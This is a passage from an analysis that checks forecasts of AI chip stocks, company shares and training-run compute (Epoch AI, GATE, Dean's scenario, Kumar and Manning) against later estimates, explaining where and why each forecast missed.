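If about 53 million H100e have been sold by the end of 2026, sales in 2027 only have to be 1.4 times those of 2026 to reach Dean's forecast of 100 million by the end of 2027. The forecast will probably be too low unless a shortage of electricity, money or memory slows the industry sharply.

### Forecasts of who has the chips and how they use them

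Dean forecast the leading company's share well. For July 2025 to February 2026, he predicted that it would have 9% of 18 million H100e, or 1.62 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million at the end of 2025. For the year from April 2026, Dean expected the share to be 14%, and outside forecasts of OpenAI's power supply imply 13% to 16% of the operating stock by the end of 2026.

The forecasts for individual owners were less accurate. Adding Dean's projected purchases for 2025 to the estimates for 2024 gives forecasts of about 4 million H100e for Google, 2.7 million for Meta and 1.5 million for xAI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google at around 5 million, though Dean had expected its share to slip from 21% to 18% by 2027. Meta had about 2.3 million at the end of 2025, and xAI only about 0.6 million. Dean's xAI forecast relied on the company's announced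 plan to spend around $30 billion on AI servers that year, which proved a poor guide.

The models differ far more on the share of the world's chips that one run uses.

| Model | How it reaches the share | Share for the largest run |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 33% for one developer × 80% for the run | 26% (16% to 40%) |
| *GATE*, from 2026 | All of the world's training, in one run | 70% |
| Dean, Agent-1 | 9% for one company × 40% for training | 3.6% |
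| Kumar and Manning, 2025 | 40% for training × 5% to 50% for the largest model | 2% to 20% |

Kumar and Manning's share is a fraction of the year's computing, while the other shares are fractions of the chips in use. For late 2026, the evidence on developers' habits and capacity suggests a share of 1% to 5% for an ordinary run and 6% to 16% for an all-out one.

Epoch AI's 26% share is above even the range for an all-out run. Correcting only this error, while keeping the stock at 385 million H100e and the run at 130 days, would lower its median from 9e29 FLOP to about 3.5e29 with a share of 10%, or to 1e29 with the 3% typical of an ordinary run. *GATE*'s 90% for 2025 is too high even if it includes every kind of research, since OpenAI used about half of its computing for research and training that year.

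Dean's 3.6% is within the ordinary range, but the run is unusually long. Using 40% of a company's chips for eight months is equivalent to using all of them for 97 days. Judging by spending, OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 together used the equivalent of all its chips for only 27 days. If the 2025 run had also used 27 days of full capacity, it would have been about 1.1e27 FLOP instead of 4e27. A developer could have devoted as much to one run as the scenario assumes, but the available records don't show that OpenAI did.

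The known training runs are also smaller than those in the scenario. In the scenario, a model trained with 1e27 FLOP is finished in May 2025 and one trained with 4e27 FLOP in February 2026. Grok 4, the largest run with a public estimate, used half as much compute as the first and an eighth as much as the second. But the largest models of 2026 have no public estimates, so nobody outside the companies can say whether one of them reached 4e27 FLOP.

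This lack of disclosure also makes Kumar and Manning's predicted counts hard to score. They expected between 3 and 11 models above 1e26 FLOP by the end of 2025. Two were public in April of that year, and Epoch AI dates the earliest, Grok-3, to February. An incomplete list can show that a forecast was too low but can't establish that it was too high, because some developers may not have disclosed their models' training compute.

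Agent-2's training period runs until March 2027, so its forecast is still unresolved. Epoch AI's figure for 2030 will be harder to test because it is a limit on what would be possible. A run larger than 5e30 FLOP would show that the limit was too low. If the largest run of 2030 is much smaller, forecasters will have to check the chip stock, the shares and the run length separately to learn whether chips were the reason.
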